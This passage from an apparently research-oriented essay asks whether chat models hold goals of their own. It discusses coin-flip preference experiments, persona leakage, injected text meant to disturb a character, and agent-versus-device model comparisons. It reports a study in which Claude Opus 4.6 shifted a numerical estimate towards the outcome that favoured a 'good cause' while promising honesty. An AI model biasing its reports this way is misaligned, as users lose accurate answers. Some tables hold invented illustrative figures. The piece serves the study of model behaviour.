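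Marks and colleagues give three competing readings of the result. On the shoggoth view, the network has taken on preferences like the assistant's. On the narrative view, it has learned to predict stories in which things go the way the assistant would like. On the operating system view, training has strengthened the assistant's traits in everything the network writes, including other people's lines (*persona leakage*). The experiment counts against the idea that a trained chatbot only predicts text, but it doesn't decide between these readings.

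Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models, using 100 pairs of harmless and harmful tasks. Each pair appeared in four versions, to cancel out preferences for heads, tails or the first task mentioned. In the chat versions, the probability of the harmless outcome was 83% for Qwen 2.5 14B but only 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. Base models stayed near 50% at every size. One small chat model, Gemma 3 4B, leaned slightly towards the harmful outcome, and Nguyen couldn't explain why.

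The developers of OLMo 3.1 released copies of the model from several stages of training, so Nguyen could find out when the bias appeared. It appeared during *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. A related model built for reasoning went through the same stages but never acquired the bias. Its pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, while the chat model's pairs ranked the assistant's conduct.

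One explanation that needs no goal is that chat training taught the models something about users. Nguyen replies that safety training contains many harmful requests, so it should make a harmful outcome seem more likely. In versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to give bad advice about extreme sports or finance, the probability of the harmless outcome fell to a little over 40%, even though the users in that training had asked ordinary questions. The bias therefore seems to follow the assistant's character. Within each of six chat models, the harmful tasks that the assistant resisted most strongly also tended to bias the predicted coin flip most. But Nguyen concludes that the results can't show whether the character is leaking into the predictions or the predictor itself has become biased.

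None of this tests recovery, because nobody disturbed a character. To test it, an experimenter could have the interviewer flip a coin to decide whether the keeper or a salesman answers her remaining questions. The slogan would come just before the flip in half of the runs. If the keeper won 50% of flips in undisturbed interviews and 70% after the slogan, the model would be using the coin to undo the disturbance. But a wronged keeper may simply be more likely to win in stories, which might also explain the harbour board's vote, so the experimenter should repeat the interview with the salesman as the wronged party, and with the base model.

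### When more is at stake

A goal should also have a stronger effect when the stakes are higher. But the inference account predicts that a character will return equally often after two injections that provide equally strong evidence against him, even if one would do far more harm.

The closest existing experiment reverses the consequence of an answer while keeping the question the same. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a stated threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In the other version, the causes were swapped. Most models gave higher or lower estimates depending on which would help the good cause. In one run, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was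 below 40 million. A summary of its reasoning shows the estimate falling from 54 million to 48, 41 and then 36 million, while the model repeatedly promised an honest answer.

In that case, consequences influenced the model, but it had no earlier course to return to. A preference can also affect an estimate without affecting other behavior. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) reports that five models all gave donation advice in line with their stated preferences, but these preferences had no significant effect on their performance in longer tasks with tools. A recovery experiment that found no effect of the stakes would therefore be weak evidence against a preference.

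If a model corrects dangerous slips faster than trivial ones, the result could also be explained without a goal. People show the same pattern, so a model that predicts human text well should reproduce it. An experiment has to distinguish this effect of prediction from a preference of the network's own.

Suppose the keeper has insisted throughout the interview that boats must pass west of the buoy. The interviewer is collecting directions for a new sailing chart in one version and for a souvenir tea towel in the other. In both, the experimenter starts the keeper's next answer with the same words, "Keep east of the buoy", which the salesman would advise because he likes the view from that side. This mistake could sink a boat only in the chart version.

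Identical words may provide different amounts of evidence in the two versions because the earlier text differs. For each version, the experimenter should calculate the log-likelihood ratio of the injected words for the keeper and the salesman, using contexts that leave no doubt who is speaking. The test would include only pairs of versions whose ratios agree to within about 0.1 nats. At a keeper probability of 60%, a gap of that size changes the probability by about 2 percentage points. The experimenter should then use dry and cheerful marker words to check that the keeper is equally probable in both versions just after the injection. The experiment would need many such pairs.

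The experimenter needs to score separately whether the speaker sounds like the keeper again and whether he corrects the direction. The keeper's voice should return equally often in both versions, but corrections may be more common for the chart because a keeper cares about wrecks. A base model shows how much of a difference prediction alone would produce. The experimenter has to match the evidence separately for the base model, since it assigns different probabilities to the words.

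A further condition puts the same words in the salesman's turn, as advice of his own. He has no reason to take them back. Here are some invented results for the share of runs in which the speaker corrects the direction:

| Whose turn | Model | Tea towel | Chart | Effect of the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper's | Base | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Keeper's | Trained | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
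| Salesman's | Base | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Salesman's | Trained | 5% | 28% | 23 points |

If the trained model's effect were also 15 points for the keeper and 3 for the salesman, inference would explain everything. An extra 25 points in the keeper's turn alone could mean that later training made the model portray keepers as more conscientious. The extra 20 points in the salesman's turn would suggest that training had made the model favor text that avoids wrecks, whoever was speaking, because the keeper's conscience can't explain them.

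Persona leakage could still explain that result if the salesman had picked up some of the assistant's concern for safety. The experimenter could instead let a printer's error decide whether "east" or "west" appears on the chart, since a printer's error has no character that could pick up that concern. If the error favoured the safe direction more often for the chart than for the tea towel, the result would resemble the biased coin, and the same competing explanations would apply.

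These versions vary what happens to boats, but a test for a goal of staying in character would vary what happens to the keeper. The interviewer could mention that one more cheerful line will end his column, or that it will make no difference. The same controls would apply.

### Comparing models with goals and models without

Scoring each of these tests as a pass or a fail loses information, because a goal may explain a result only slightly better than inference does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a direct way to compare the two kinds of explanation. It calls a system a *device* if we describe it by rules that turn inputs into outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal and assume that it pursues that goal more or less effectively. The same system can have both descriptions. We can describe a thermostat by the rule "heat when cold" or by the goal of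 keeping a certain temperature, and neither description is much simpler than the other.

Each side consists of many specific models, weighted by their prior probabilities. Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each side as a whole. If both sides start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) / [P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices)]

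One experiment compared device models and agent models of a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. The agent models headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device models fit better by about 19 nats. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent models fit better by 6.9 nats, or about 940 to 1. When it followed the walls, a simple turning rule predicted its moves better than a goal of avoiding the walls did, even though it looked as if it had that goal.

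In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to another. Device models explained this path better than models of an agent with only one goal, by about 28 nats. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change goals, the agent models explained it better by 34 nats. Whether the triangle counts as an agent therefore depends on which device and agent models are allowed, and so on the observer's prior knowledge, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative.

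The same thing happens with the keeper. Suppose an injection leaves him at 60%, and he returns in 78 of 100 runs. The table compares four explanations by their total surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability each assigned to the observed series of results. A lower total is better.

| Explanation | Predicted return rate | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Inference only | 60% | 60.0 |
| Inference plus a one-nat preference for the keeper | 80% | 52.8 |
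| A preference of unknown strength and direction | Every rate equally likely | 55.0 |
| Inference, with half of the otherwise lost keepers resuming after the interruption | 80% | 52.8 |

A preference of exactly one nat is favored over plain inference by about 1,300 to 1. If nobody specified its strength in advance, the ratio drops to about 150 to 1, because the explanation then spreads its probability over many return rates. The explanation in the last row involves no goal and does exactly as well as the one-nat preference. If a researcher left it out, the result would look like strong evidence for a goal. Another thousand runs won't separate these two explanations, because they predict the same results in this experiment. The researcher needs a test for which they predict different results, such as swapping the keeper and the salesman.

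For this use, the devices should include copying, attractors and trained habits as well as the variants of inference. If the list grew without limit, though, it would contain a device that imitates each agent, which is another form of the earlier problem with unrestricted characters. Orseau and colleagues note that the broadest class of computable devices can then fall behind the agents by at most a fixed amount, which reflects the length of the imitating program.

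Their "agent" also doesn't have to contain a goal. Their example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move without searching ahead. That part only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. Evidence for the agent description would therefore show that a goal is a useful way to describe the model's behaviour, but not whether the goal belonged to the character or the network.

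MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. They assume the system pursues the goal with whatever degree of competence best fits its behaviour, and that its choices are otherwise as random as possible. If a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

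The score suits recovery experiments because it is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. It also falls when the goal becomes easier to reach, because more ways of acting would then succeed by accident. By this standard, returning to a keeper whose probability is 99.995% is very little evidence of a goal, since nearly any sensible predictor would do it.

MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on the text it produces. If the text itself can be the goal, any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the maximum score, whatever it writes. An experimenter should therefore score something the text brings about, such as whether a magazine editor prints the warning about the reef. Comparing the model with random choice is also too weak a test, because a model that only predicts what a determined keeper would write will get the warning printed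 much more often than one that chooses words at random. It would then get a positive score without any preference of its own. The comparison by Orseau and colleagues lets the researcher specify a stronger alternative than random choice.

### If inference fails

If a model showed one of these patterns and no reasonable version of the inference account fit, that would refute only one of the explanations that don't require a goal. Kelly's *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models* lists four possible reasons why a model keeps to a way of behaving. The context may make it probable. Training may have strengthened the way into it more than the way out. The model's own output may keep reinforcing it. Or the network's activations may settle into attractors, stable regions that are hard to leave. None of the four requires a goal, and only the first and part of the third fall under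 inference.

Kelly proposes a test to distinguish them but reports no measurements. The test is to steer a model into a way of behaving and back out, then compare how strong a push each direction needs. If context alone is responsible, the two pushes should be about equal. If the model is harder to steer out than in, that would point to one of the other three explanations. If small pushes out have little effect until the behavior changes suddenly, that would point to attractors.

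The inference account predicts unequal pushes, however, if the prior favours one character. Suppose 10 nats of context support whichever character is speaking, and the prior favours the assistant by 5 nats. Steering then has to supply 15 nats to push the assistant out but only 5 to bring it in, a threefold difference that requires no attractor. The account can also produce a sudden exit, as in the fixed-speaker interview, where the keeper's probability fell from 98% to 2% between eight and twelve injected tokens. But it predicts that entry and exit are equally sudden once their different starting points are taken into account, so a gradual entry combined with a sudden exit would count against it.

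An attractor could easily cause too many returns, returns against the evidence and overshooting, much as repeated paraphrasing pulled texts into a cycle whatever the prompt. But it has no obvious way to make recovery differ between a chart and a tea towel when the evidence is equal. A trained habit could do that, because developers reward caution about danger, and it could also make a model write "wait" after almost any odd sentence. But habits come from particular kinds of training, so they should weaken with newly invented characters, unfamiliar dangers and forms of text that no developer rewarded. An experimenter who had ruled out inference would need to vary those next.
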